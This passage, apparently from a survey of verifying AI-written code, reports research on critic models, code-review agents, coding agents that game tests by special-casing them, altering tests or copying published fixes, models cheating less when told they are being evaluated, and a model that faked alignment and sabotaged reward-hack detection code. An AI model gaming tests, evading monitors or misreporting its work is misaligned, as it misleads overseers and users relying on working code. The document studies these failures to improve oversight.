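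The control run probably had the same length limits. If so, they cannot explain why the two-test reward misled raters so much more than the full one. The story half no longer offers much support for the paper's general claim, but the programming result is still a reason to be wary of a reward and a human check that share the same gaps. That result comes from one small model and from students working under time pressure, and the researchers did not test whether more skilled raters would do better.

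### Planting bugs to train a critic

One way to help raters is to give them a list of suspected faults. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write such lists. CriticGPT reads a question and an answer containing code, quotes passages from the answer and comments on what is wrong with each.

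Bugs that human raters miss are also a problem when training a critic by RLHF, because a rater who can't find the bugs in a program can't tell which critique found them. To get around this, OpenAI had contractors insert the bugs themselves.

1. A contractor edits code written by ChatGPT to add a subtle bug, then describes the bug as if they had caught it in a code review.
2. The contractor runs an existing critic on the code three times and checks that it misses the bug at least once. OpenAI did not enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.
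3. The same contractor compares three critiques by models with their own description. They rate whether each critique caught the planted bug, missed other serious problems, invented problems or complained about trivial ones, and how good it was overall.
4. The usual RLHF steps follow, with a reward model trained on the overall ratings.

In the sum task, a contractor could delete the line that removes zeros and negative numbers from the repaired program, and would then know exactly which bug a good critique should mention. Contractors agreed with one another more often about critiques of planted bugs than about critiques of ordinary low-rated answers. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in OpenAI's automated evaluations.

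A search procedure then lengthened the critiques. It repeatedly made the critic quote another passage, sampled several comments and kept the more promising ones. From 28 candidate critiques, it chose the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward model score}+\lambda\times\text{number of quoted passages}$$

A larger λ favours critiques that raise more points. In the version OpenAI used for most of its results, critiques quoted four passages on average.

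### What CriticGPT found and what it invented

OpenAI compared these critiques with reviews by contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and took a median of about 50 minutes per example. Other contractors judged the critiques without knowing who had written them. On code with planted bugs, they preferred the models' critiques more than 80% of the time, and the models caught substantially more of the bugs than the reviewers did.

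OpenAI also tested CriticGPT on naturally occurring errors, which ChatGPT had made and an earlier rater had noticed. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to the human one in 62.8% of these comparisons. These bugs were generally easier for people to spot than the planted ones. The set excluded natural bugs that the first rater had missed, so the result does not show how well CriticGPT finds those.

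McAleese and colleagues attribute the reviewers' weaker results mainly to shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. They think people who could beat the models could be found.

One example shows both the strength and the weakness of CriticGPT. The task was to open a file only if it was inside the directory /safedir, and ChatGPT's program checked whether the file's path began with that text. CriticGPT flagged that files in a similarly named directory, such as /safedir-old, would pass the check. This is a real security hole that a test with an ordinary outside path would miss. But CriticGPT also flagged the program for opening files only for reading, although the task required nothing else.

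Trivial or invented complaints were common. CriticGPT made fewer of them than ChatGPT, but many more than people did. A critique with more comments is likely to find more bugs but also to make more false claims. Raising λ therefore tends to improve recall, the share of real bugs that a reviewer reports, and to lower precision, the share of the reviewer's comments that are right.

### Why a person and a critic do better together

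In another part of the experiment, contractors began their review with CriticGPT's comments already filled in. They often left these comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own. The resulting reviews were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's but contained fewer invented or trivial problems. Adjusting λ alone could not produce reviews that did as well on both measures.

Checking a critic's comment is easier than finding a bug, because the reviewer only has to examine a specific claim about a specific line, rather than search the whole program without knowing whether it contains a bug. The critic does more of the searching, and the reviewer can remove claims they find to be false. This helps less with bugs the critic overlooked, since reviewers seldom added comments, and it fails when a false claim convinces the reviewer.

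Contractors preferred reviews by these teams to unaided human reviews 60.4% of the time. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) describes this as people with help outperforming those without it 60% of the time, but the figure counts preferences, not bugs found. Contractors preferred reviews by CriticGPT alone to unaided human reviews about as often (62.8%), so the teams' advantage over CriticGPT was that they made fewer false claims.

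OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers, most of them not about code, that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second person agreed 24% of the time that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters gave a similarly low rating to 6% of the answers that a first rater had called flawless. The 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, so the difference between the two figures does not measure how much the critic improved raters' judgment.

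Critiques did not help significantly in an experiment with contest problems, where contractors saw a correct program and a wrong one and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running either. The researchers had sampled many programs to find pairs that people struggled to tell apart, and the critic could not spot the bugs in the wrong ones. This resembles the study of misled raters, where training had favoured wrong programs that pass a quick check. CriticGPT's success with planted bugs is therefore weak evidence that it would have protected the students in that study.

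OpenAI did not test whether ratings made with a critic's help lead to a better code model, because that would have required separate training runs. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics could remove some human biases but introduce consistent new ones. They also note that planted bugs differ from the errors models make naturally. Before the search step, CriticGPT could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT on natural bugs, partly because training had made it more cautious.

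They suggested having models plant the bugs instead, and researchers training agents to fix bugs later did so. *BugPilot* (2025) reports that agents told to insert bugs produced simpler and less varied ones than those in real projects. Harder bugs came from asking agents to add a feature and keeping the cases where they accidentally broke an existing test. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), one prompt tells a model to delete working code and then weaken the tests that would expose the damage. Both methods use existing tests to confirm a bug, so neither supplies examples of the faults that a project's tests already miss.

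### OpenAI's code reviewer

CriticGPT reviewed only short answers. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor for real projects, which OpenAI trained as part of GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It reviews every pull request at OpenAI, and by October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 external pull requests a day.

OpenAI deliberately gave up some recall for precision, on the grounds that developers stop using a noisy reviewer. *CR-Bench* (2026) reports the same complaint from engineers who used other review agents. A comment is worth making, according to Trębacz and colleagues, when its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost, so the reviewer should look for comments that maximise

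$$P(\text{correct})\,C_{\text{saved}}-C_{\text{verification}}-P(\text{incorrect})\,C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

Suppose a bug would take an hour to deal with later, checking a comment about it takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20 minutes. The comment is worth checking if it has more than a 37.5% chance of being right. If the bug would take ten hours, a 5% chance is enough. A style comment that saves five minutes is never worth ten minutes of checking, even if it is certain to be correct.

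When GPT-5 saw only the changed lines, it found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. With the whole repository and the ability to run code, it both caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Whether a change is safe often depends on code elsewhere. For instance, the faulty sum function sorts the caller's list, and to tell that this matters, a reviewer has to find a caller that relies on the original order.

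Trębacz and colleagues recommend against using the same verifier for training and review. A verifier used in training can be oversensitive and have extra information about what the task requires, whereas a deployed reviewer has to infer what the developer meant and raise few enough false alarms to keep the developer's trust. A code model trained to satisfy the reviewer might also become overly cautious or stylised in ways that make later reviews less useful.

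At OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the comments, and more than 80% of the reactions to comments were positive. These figures are encouraging, but developers can misjudge a comment. In a talk of the same title, Trębacz recalls several comments on her own code that at first seemed mistaken. She found that the reviewer was right only after an hour of investigation. Even the experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired for evaluation found it hard to judge comments on code they did not maintain.

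She also says that people have begun to treat the reviewer's approval as a sign that code is safe to deploy. Choosing precision makes this reliance riskier, because a reviewer that reports only confident findings will leave out some real bugs. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer merged changes later needed bug fixes, but give no figures.

Another risk is that the same underlying model, which both writes and reviews code, could learn to produce faults that its own review misses. OpenAI looks for signs of this by comparing how often authors act on the reviewer's comments. They acted on 46% of comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 53% on those written by people. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both. The comparison cannot settle whether the model has learned to produce such faults, because the reviewer leaves no comment on a fault it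 misses.

### How developers responded in 2026

Anthropic released a review system in March 2026 that runs several agents in parallel to look for bugs and checks their findings before posting them. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), the share of the company's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. An average review took about 20 minutes and cost $15 to $25. A person still had to approve each change.

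Independent researchers have studied review agents on public projects, and their results look very different. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, analysed developers' replies to CodeRabbit, a popular review agent, up to September 2025. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, counted how often developers marked comments by three other agents as resolved.

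| Source | Reviewer | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trębacz and colleagues | OpenAI's reviewer, internal use | Comments followed by a code change | 52.7% |
| Anthropic | Claude Code Review, internal use | Findings that engineers marked incorrect | Under 1% |
| Lin and colleagues | CodeRabbit | Comments accepted, among those with a reply | 36.4% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Copilot | Comments marked resolved | 72.9% |
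| Cynthia and colleagues | Cursor | Comments marked resolved | 67.2% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Codex | Comments marked resolved | 54.8% |

Much of the difference may come from what each source counted. Only about 9% of CodeRabbit's comments received a reply, and a developer who agrees may fix the code without answering. Marking a comment as resolved does not prove that anyone followed it. Cynthia and colleagues also read 470 discussions under unresolved comments and found that the developer had accepted the advice in 114 of them. Anthropic's figure would be low even for a poor reviewer if engineers ignored bad findings without marking them.

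Developers rejected 56.3% of the CodeRabbit comments they answered. In 43.3% of those rejections, or about a quarter of all the comments with replies, the reported problem did not exist. In another 23.7% of rejections, the developer had chosen the imperfect solution on purpose. One had left out error handling because the program was only a prototype. A reviewer can't learn such reasons from the code unless someone has written them down.

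The acceptance rate for CodeRabbit's comments rose by about half a percentage point a month over two years. The share of rejections due to invalid suggestions fell, while the share due to conflicts with developers' intentions or preferences rose. More capable models appear to make fewer technical mistakes, so missing information about developers' intent is a larger part of the remaining problem.

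### How many bugs automated reviewers find

Developers' responses are a poor measure of recall, because nobody can respond to a comment that the reviewer did not make. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) measured recall with bugs from the history of real projects. Human reviewers had caught some of these bugs before the change was merged into the project, and others were discovered only afterwards. The researchers restored each project to its state at the time and gave a review agent the change that introduced the bug, without telling it that there was a bug. Three language models then judged whether any of the agent's top five findings described the known bug. Their verdicts agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 40 reviews.

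On 1,000 tasks from open-source projects, the best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs. An agent with Opus 4.6, a model from five months earlier, had found 47.7%. The best agent found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before the merge and 64.2% of those found later, which had got past whatever review the project carried out.

The benchmark limits the agent to five findings but does not otherwise penalise false alarms, so an agent can score high while making four useless comments for every good one. It also contains only bugs that people eventually found. Results were up to 25.5% lower on 800 tasks from one company's private code, which the models could not have seen in training. Yang and colleagues attribute part of the drop to bugs that a reviewer could not recognise from the changed lines alone.

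Agents did worse on large, mixed changes and on bugs that involved distant parts of a project. Some relied on misleading descriptions or code comments. They also seldom ran the code; the best model did so in under 10% of its steps. Prompting agents to explore more improved results by up to 5.8% and raised the cost by 10%. Using several agents improved results by 4.7% but cost more than five times as much.

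A model that finds more bugs does not necessarily help the people who read its reviews catch more. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers received reviews written by a language model. The developers found more minor problems but no more serious ones, saved no time and felt no more confident. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 54% of developers said that AI comments were incomplete at least half the time. Many teams write instructions for each repository to improve the comments, and a quarter include lessons from human reviews in those instructions.

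Reliance on these tools may also weaken human review over time. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) uses practitioners' accounts to argue that people learn to review code by reviewing it closely, and that automation takes away some of this practice and some of the shared project knowledge that comes from it. The argument is plausible, but the accounts are opinions rather than measurements of skill, and the practitioners disagree about whether automated review improves code at all.

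## Solutions that pass the tests without doing the task, 2025 to 2026

A reward based only on test results does not depend on how the agent made the tests pass. By 2025 agents were often passing the tests without doing the task. They wrote special cases for the visible tests, altered the tests or the software that runs them, or found the published fix.

Better tests can help with the first two behaviours but not with the third. An agent that copies the published fix submits correct code, so no test of that code can detect the copying. This is harmful because the model learns to look for published fixes, which don't exist for new bugs.

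### How training finds the weak point

With an ordinary false positive, such as the faulty sum program, the gap in the tests did not cause the mistake. In reward hacking, training itself favours whatever gets through the gap. Suppose a share *s* of an agent's attempts at a problem use a shortcut. Those attempts pass with probability *a*, and honest attempts pass with probability *h*. On average, a shortcut attempt beats the mean reward by

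$$(1-s)(a-h)$$

GRPO scores each attempt against the mean reward. If 1% of attempts use a shortcut that always works, and honest attempts pass 20% of the time, the mean is 0.208. A shortcut attempt scores 0.792 above the mean, while an honest attempt averages 0.008 below it. An honest success gets the same reward as a shortcut, but four out of five honest attempts fail, and training makes those less likely. The shortcut therefore becomes more common with each update, and its lead over honest attempts is largest on problems the agent can rarely solve honestly. The calculation assumes that the agent tries the shortcut at least occasionally, since training cannot reinforce something the agent never tries.

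Experiments support this account. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) covers coding and other tasks in which a model can follow the instructions literally but miss their purpose. Every frontier model tested did so, Grok 4 most often and the Claude models least. Reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially raised the rate of this behavior.

### What Qwen's agents did

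In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team measured these behaviours in their own training through an automated review of Qwen-Turbo's runs. The review covered the commands the model issued, the files it opened and edited, and its use of the network. The table shows how often the main behaviours occurred and how often the runs containing them passed.

| Behaviour | Share of runs | Pass rate of those runs |
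|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100% | 59.99% |
| Finding a stored solution | 4.32% | 72.34% |
| Looking up a fix outside the project | 7.03% | 61.69% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Altering the tests | 3.69% | 47.29% |
| Altering the software that runs the tests | 8.25% | 41.47% |

The team had blocked some of the easier shortcuts by removing later changes from each project's history and cutting off the network where a task didn't need it. They think this is why most of the behaviours brought no advantage. Pass rates could also have been low because the agent altered tests mainly when it was stuck on a hard task and likely to fail anyway.

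Runs that found a stored solution passed 12.35 percentage points more often than average, but they were rare, so they made up only about 5% of all passing runs. By the calculation above, training should still make this kind of success more common. Blocking known routes in advance cannot prevent all of it, because agents change what they look for, and where, as they improve.

The team therefore began monitoring the agent's actions during training. The monitor checks the full record of a run against a list of suspicious patterns. A match lowers the run's reward, even if the tests passed. Periodically, a reviewing agent reads recent runs, especially those that passed or triggered the monitor, and looks for new shortcuts. The team adds recurring ones to the list.

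### Why the pass rate hid the decline

The next table compares training with and without the monitor. A clean pass is one that the monitor did not flag. The last column gives the ordinary pass rate, which includes both clean and flagged passes.

| Benchmark | Monitor used in training | Clean passes | Flagged passes | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | No | 36.49% | 41.35% | 77.84% |
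| SWE-bench Verified | Yes | 64.98% | 0.70% | 65.68% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | No | 50.73% | 23.76% | 74.49% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Yes | 66.33% | 0.84% | 67.17% |
| SWE-bench Pro | No | 33.43% | 20.61% | 54.04% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Yes | 50.27% | 0.13% | 50.40% |
| Average | No | 40.22% | 28.57% | 68.79% |
| Average | Yes | 60.53% | 0.56% | 61.09% |

The unmonitored agent had a higher ordinary pass rate on all three benchmarks, by almost eight points on average. Towards the end of its training, clean passes fell sharply and flagged passes replaced them, but the pass rate stayed high because it counts both.

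Monitoring raised clean passes from 40.22% to 60.53% mainly by increasing the number of tasks the agent attempted without a flagged shortcut. Without the monitor, about 62% of runs had no flag, and roughly 65% of those passed. With it, nearly 99% had no flag, and about 61% of those passed. The success rate on unflagged runs was similar in both cases, so the rise does not necessarily mean that monitoring made the agent a better programmer. The comparison is rough, because the unmonitored agent may have used shortcuts mostly on harder tasks. It may also have been able to solve some of the flagged tasks without shortcuts, in which case 40.22% understates its ability.

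The larger uncertainty is about the word "clean", which means only that the monitor raised no flag. Training penalised the agent for triggering this same monitor, so we would expect few flagged passes whether the agent stopped taking shortcuts or switched to ones missing from the list. Regular updates to the list reduce this problem, but a model also carries out the reviews for those updates. It would be a stronger test if people, or a monitor not used in training, checked a sample of the clean passes. A clean pass can also be an ordinary false positive.

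Models are far from reliable at recognising reward hacking. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) assembled 517 coding sessions, about half of them containing a hack. A model generated the sessions, and three software engineers checked them. The best detector, GPT-5.2, scored 63% when it could compare several sessions and 45% when it judged each one alone, on a measure that penalises both missed hacks and false alarms. Qwen's monitor has a list of known patterns, so its error rate may differ, but these scores are a reason to measure it separately.

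### Tasks that no honest program can pass

No detector is needed if a task is impossible to pass honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates such tasks by changing the tests of existing benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. A one-off change alters one expected result. In the sum task, the test could require 38 instead of 37 for the list that begins 10, 20, 30. A conflicting change keeps the original test and adds a contradictory one, so the same list must give both 37 and 38.

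Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the changes to the tests. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers discarded any changed test that either the original fix or the unfixed code could pass. They gave agents full access to the tests and up to ten submissions, told them not to modify the tests, and asked them to stop and explain if a test contradicted the instructions. Since agents can pass the changed tests only by violating the instructions, the ideal score is zero and the pass rate measures how often they cheat.

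GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off versions of short contest problems. More capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly altered the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods.

The one-off figure may reflect something milder than cheating. Programmers often treat a test as more exact than a description, and an agent that follows the test may be making the same judgment, although here it was told to do otherwise. This defence does not apply to the conflicting version, because no consistent function can return two different answers for the same list, so GPT-5's 54% on that version is stronger evidence of cheating.

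Small changes to the set-up had large effects, as the conflicting tasks show.

| Change in set-up | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, contest problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions, SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions, SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and call for a person, SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
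| Option to stop and call for a person, SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| Several submissions instead of one, SWE-bench | Average of all models | 33% | 38% |

The loosest instructions told the model to follow the specification and also pass all the tests, which is impossible because the two conflict. The strictest told it to stop if they disagreed. On the larger projects, giving the model an explicit way to stop reduced cheating by GPT-5 and o3, and by much more than stricter wording did for GPT-5. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero but also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks, since agents use tests to find honest mistakes. Making the tests read-only preserved those scores and stopped agents from altering the tests, but agents could still write code that special-cased them.

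Every pass on these tasks is a known cheat, so Zhong and colleagues could also measure how many cheats a monitoring model catches. The monitors they tried caught 86% to 89% of the cheats on the contest problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench, which is closer to the tasks Qwen was trained on.

### Rates for newer models

Developers now run similar tests before releasing a model. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model hacked 37.5% of impossible coding problems, or 20.0% with a prompt that discouraged hacking. The rates for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. The prompt cut the newer model's rate by nearly half and the older one's by only a sixth, so most of the improvement was in following an explicit instruction.

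*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a November 2026 report from outside testers, found cheating rates of about 10% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, averaged over an unfinished benchmark of tasks designed to tempt a model into cheating. Outside two environments, Fable 5.2 almost never cheated. In one environment, its rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt said that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence had little effect on Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 did exploit a flawed grader on a real benchmark task. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the pattern holds, a low cheating rate on tasks that look like tests may be a poor guide to how a model behaves in ordinary work.

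Another way to measure the problem is to block shortcuts and see how far scores fall. Cursor ran agents in a standard set-up and a stricter one. Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting passed 91.16% of tasks in the first and 82.03% in the second. Newer models generally had larger gaps, though GPT models did not follow this trend. Cursor's own Composer 2.5 had the largest gap on SWE-bench Pro, and the company no longer treats the model's standard score as reliable because it reflects both coding ability and access to known fixes. This method does not rely on a monitor's judgment, but it detects only the shortcuts that the stricter set-up blocks.

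### Auditing the training tasks

All these rates depend on the agent as well as the tests. Rajan (2026) measured this directly in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* by having different models attack the same tests. Each model received the issue, the tests and part of the reference fix, and wrote changes meant to pass the tests without solving the issue. Rajan then ran each passing change on further inputs and called a task hackable if the change's results differed from those of the reference fix.

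With the reference fix visible, Claude Sonnet 4 could hack 22.4% of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 could hack 57.8%. Sonnet 5.5's rate was 32.0% when the fix was hidden, as it would be from an agent in training. Some of these hacks may be valid solutions, since a bug can have several valid fixes and a patch can differ from the reference without being wrong. If only differences on inputs mentioned in the issue are counted, the rates with the fix visible were 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5. The tasks come from only two projects, but both models attacked the same tests. An audit with an older model can therefore approve tasks that a stronger agent will exploit.

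Rajan also examined 873 runs that developers had used to train an open coding agent, SWE-agent-LM-32B, by imitation. The changes in all of these runs had passed the tests, but 169 (19.4%) gave a different result from the reference fix on a case that the issue describes. A language model judged 60 of the 169 to be wrong fixes, 91 harmless and 18 unclear. In 15 of the harmless cases, the agent's change followed the issue more closely than the reference fix did. By these judgments, the tests had accepted a wrong fix in 6.9% of the 873 runs, or between 6.4% and 10.5% depending on which model reviews are counted. No person labelled any of the cases.

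The 60 wrong fixes include both special-casing and incomplete repairs that look like honest mistakes, so 6.9% is the overall rate of false positives, not the rate of special-casing. The distinction matters less for training, because the model learns to imitate both.

The hacks an attacker can find also differ from the changes agents usually submit. On DeepSWE, a benchmark from 2026, Rajan's attacker could hack 9 of 112 tasks, but a strict review found only 12 of 1,344 passing changes from leading models to be wrong. Another audit, *TestJack*, rejected 43.5% of passing runs on DeepSWE, using different models, runs and criteria for what counts as wrong. Rajan describes the count of 12 as a minimum, so the true rate could lie almost anywhere between the two audits' results.

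Repairing weak tests automatically is harder than finding them. When a language model wrote new tests to block the hacks, 61.9% of the tests that gave a usable result also rejected the reference fix, so using them would have replaced false positives with false negatives. Running every new test on both the reference fix and the wrong fix solves this. With that check, Rajan's system produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-agent-LM data.

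It is unclear how much such errors damage a model's coding ability. Rajan makes no claim about this, but cites an experiment with GRPO on MBPP in which weak tests changed the score on new problems by only 0.20 points. MBPP's short exercises may offer fewer shortcuts than large projects, so this result may not apply to coding agents.

### When cheating on tests spreads

Learning to hack tests may also make a model behave worse outside them. Anthropic researchers published evidence of this in November 2025, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues took a pretrained model, told it about reward hacks through extra training documents or a prompt, and trained it on real Anthropic coding environments that they knew to be vulnerable. The model learned to hack the environments, and it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had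 trained it to. It cooperated with users who had harmful aims, and in its written reasoning it pretended to share its developers' goals. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage that code in 12% of runs.

After ordinary RLHF safety training, the model behaved well in conversations similar to the training conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training helped, and so did preventing the hacking.

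The most unusual remedy was to tell the model during training that taking shortcuts was acceptable in that setting, which the researchers call inoculation prompting. Their explanation is that a model learns from human writing to associate cheating with other kinds of wrongdoing, so training it to cheat against instructions also makes the other kinds more likely. If the instructions allow the shortcut, taking it no longer implies a general willingness to do wrong. This reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, although the model still took shortcuts more than 99% of the time.

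The experiment shows that the spread can happen under conditions chosen to produce hacking, but not how often it happens in normal training. Inoculation prompting does not stop the hacking itself, so a developer who wants working code still needs sound tests or a check on how the agent passed them.

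## Judges, evaluator agents and proof checkers, 2025 to 2026

Reliable tests are not always available. Collections of contest problems with carefully checked tests hold only tens of thousands of problems. Tests cannot easily check whether a web page looks right, and a whole new project may need hundreds of tests that nobody has written. For such tasks, developers have tried models that score code without running it, judges that follow a checklist, agents that inspect a project, and software that checks mathematical proofs.

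### Scoring code without running it

A reward model for code gives only a score, unlike the critic models of 2024, which wrote comments for people to read. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CodeScaler*, built a reward model because good tests are scarce. Their main dataset, DeepCoder, has 24,000 problems with verified tests. Larger collections rely on tests written by models, which worked less well for training. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 33.5% on four benchmarks after training on one such collection, compared with 37.0% after training on DeepCoder.

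To get training data for CodeScaler, the researchers trained this Qwen model on DeepCoder with GRPO and saved the programs it wrote during training. They made 52,574 pairs, each with one program that passed every test and one that failed at least one. CodeScaler learned to give the passing program the higher score, using the same formula as a reward model in RLHF but with test results in place of human choices. The researchers also added programs written for a different problem as examples of bad answers. Otherwise, a model in training might have earned a high score with tidy code that didn't do what the problem asked.

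When CodeScaler supplies the reward, an answer must contain a single block of grammatically valid code. If *s* is the raw score, the reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}\ln(1+e^{s}) & \text{if the code is valid}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The logarithm keeps the reward for valid code above zero and hardly changes high scores. A raw score of −5 becomes 0.007, while 10.94, the average for correct programs, stays at 10.94.

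The table shows average accuracy on the four benchmarks after training on DeepCoder problems with different rewards.

| Reward | Qwen 8B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.96% | 31.79% |
| Skywork, a general reward model | 29.33% | 35.08% |
| AceCodeRM, an earlier reward model for code | 33.19% | 38.17% |
| Test results | 37.01% | 39.12% |
| CodeScaler | 38.56% | 43.35% |

CodeScaler is trained on test results but can be a better reward than the tests themselves. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to its finer scores. Even when every attempt at a problem fails, CodeScaler ranks some of the failures above others, so the code model still has something to learn from.

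The researchers then added 20,000 problems without tests, and the smaller model reached 39.60%. They describe this as a gain of 14.64 points over the starting model, but 13.60 of those points came from training on the original problems, so the extra problems added only about one point. The method still depends on tests, because CodeScaler learned from test results.

Given one correct and one incorrect program, CodeScaler scored the correct one higher 87.9% of the time. The programs came from the same model and problem set as CodeScaler's training pairs, so it may do worse on unfamiliar code. When choosing among eight programs, it did about as well as a method that writes and runs new tests, and took 0.31 seconds per problem instead of 3.20.

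Its errors show a preference for long code. Wrong programs that ranked first in their group were on average 28% longer than correct programs that ranked first in theirs. One problem asked for the fewest swaps needed to move all the black balls in a row to the right. A correct program of 278 characters scored 3.97, while a wrong one of 661 characters, which in effect moved the black balls to the left, scored 7.53. Under the preference formula, that difference means a 97% chance that the wrong program is better.

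A code model in training could exploit this by padding its programs. Zhu and colleagues tested for this reward hacking by extending one training run from 250 to 650 steps. The score and the true pass rate kept rising together, which is reassuring for runs of that length, but a model that is stronger or trained for longer might still learn to exploit the weakness.

### When wrong programs are nearly right

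In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) studied verifiers that reason in writing before giving a verdict. The verifier receives two to five programs for a contest problem and has to pick the only one that passes all of the roughly 25 tests. Sets of each size are equally common, so random guessing succeeds 32.1% of the time, the average of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5.

The researchers trained verifiers of three sizes on 50,000 lists in which the wrong programs passed at most half of their tests. A correct choice earned a reward of 1, a wrong one 0, and an answer in the wrong format −1. They then evaluated the verifiers on new problems, including sets that differed from the training data in one respect.

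| Programs in the lists | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 49.6% | 74.8% | 88.0% |
| Written by stronger models | 46.1% | 67.3% | 83.7% |
| Edited to make wrong code look better and correct code worse | 41.0% | 65.0% | 83.7% |
| Wrong programs that pass 70% to 90% of tests | 40.7% | 53.1% | 66.8% |

The largest verifier remained accurate with stronger authors and misleading edits, but it picked a wrong program from a third of the lists where the wrong programs were nearly right. The faulty sum program, which passes two of the three w3resource tests, is a similar case. Such near misses should become more common as a code model improves, so the verifier is likely to be least accurate late in training.

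A verifier used as a reward must also rank the wrong programs sensibly. The researchers measured this with Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The largest verifier scored 0.60 on lists like those in training and 0.31 on the near misses.

Longer reasoning helped the large verifier most. Raising the reasoning limit during training from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000 increased its average accuracy from 62.7% to 80.5%, while the smallest verifier improved from 37.8% to 44.4%. The full method cost about $37 per training step for the large verifier. A cheaper version, which learned from a fixed set of good and bad verdicts, cost about $7 and was 6.7 points less accurate on average. On near misses, where the faults are small, the cheaper version did just as well (67.6%, against 66.8% for the full method).

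Every list in the study contains a correct program, so these figures do not show whether a verifier would detect that all of a model's samples are wrong, which may happen on a hard problem.

### Checklists for web pages

*The Verification Horizon* describes a language model that judges web pages against a checklist. The model receives the user's request, the page's source code and several screenshots, then scores each item from 0 to 10. The average checklist has about 26 items, of which 38% concern what the page does and the rest its content, appearance, layout, ease of use and technical quality. The model is instructed to give a partly working feature no more than 7 and to choose the lower score when in doubt.

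The Qwen Team found that checklists also helped human raters agree with one another more often, partly because raters with a checklist were less inclined to favour a striking page that did not work.

The team compared the judge with human annotations on 671 tasks and eight models. They measured how well the judge ranked the models overall and how often it agreed with people when comparing two pages.

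| Judge model | Instructions | Ranking of models (Spearman correlation) | Agreement on single comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Default | 0.810 | 40.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Strict | 0.810 | 41.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | Default | 0.905 | 34.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | Strict | 0.905 | 36.1% |

A Spearman correlation compares two rankings, with 1 for identical order and −1 for reversed order. Eight models form 28 pairs, and Kendall correlations of 0.714 and 0.786 for the same rankings imply that the judges ordered 24 or 25 of those pairs as people did. That is a good result, but it seems hard to reconcile with agreement of only 34% to 41% on single comparisons.

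Averaging explains much of the contrast. A model's rank depends on all of its pages, so mistakes on individual pages can cancel out if they don't consistently favour one model. But averaging alone does not explain agreement below 50%. If every comparison had a winner, a judge that was wrong more often than right would tend to reverse the ranking.

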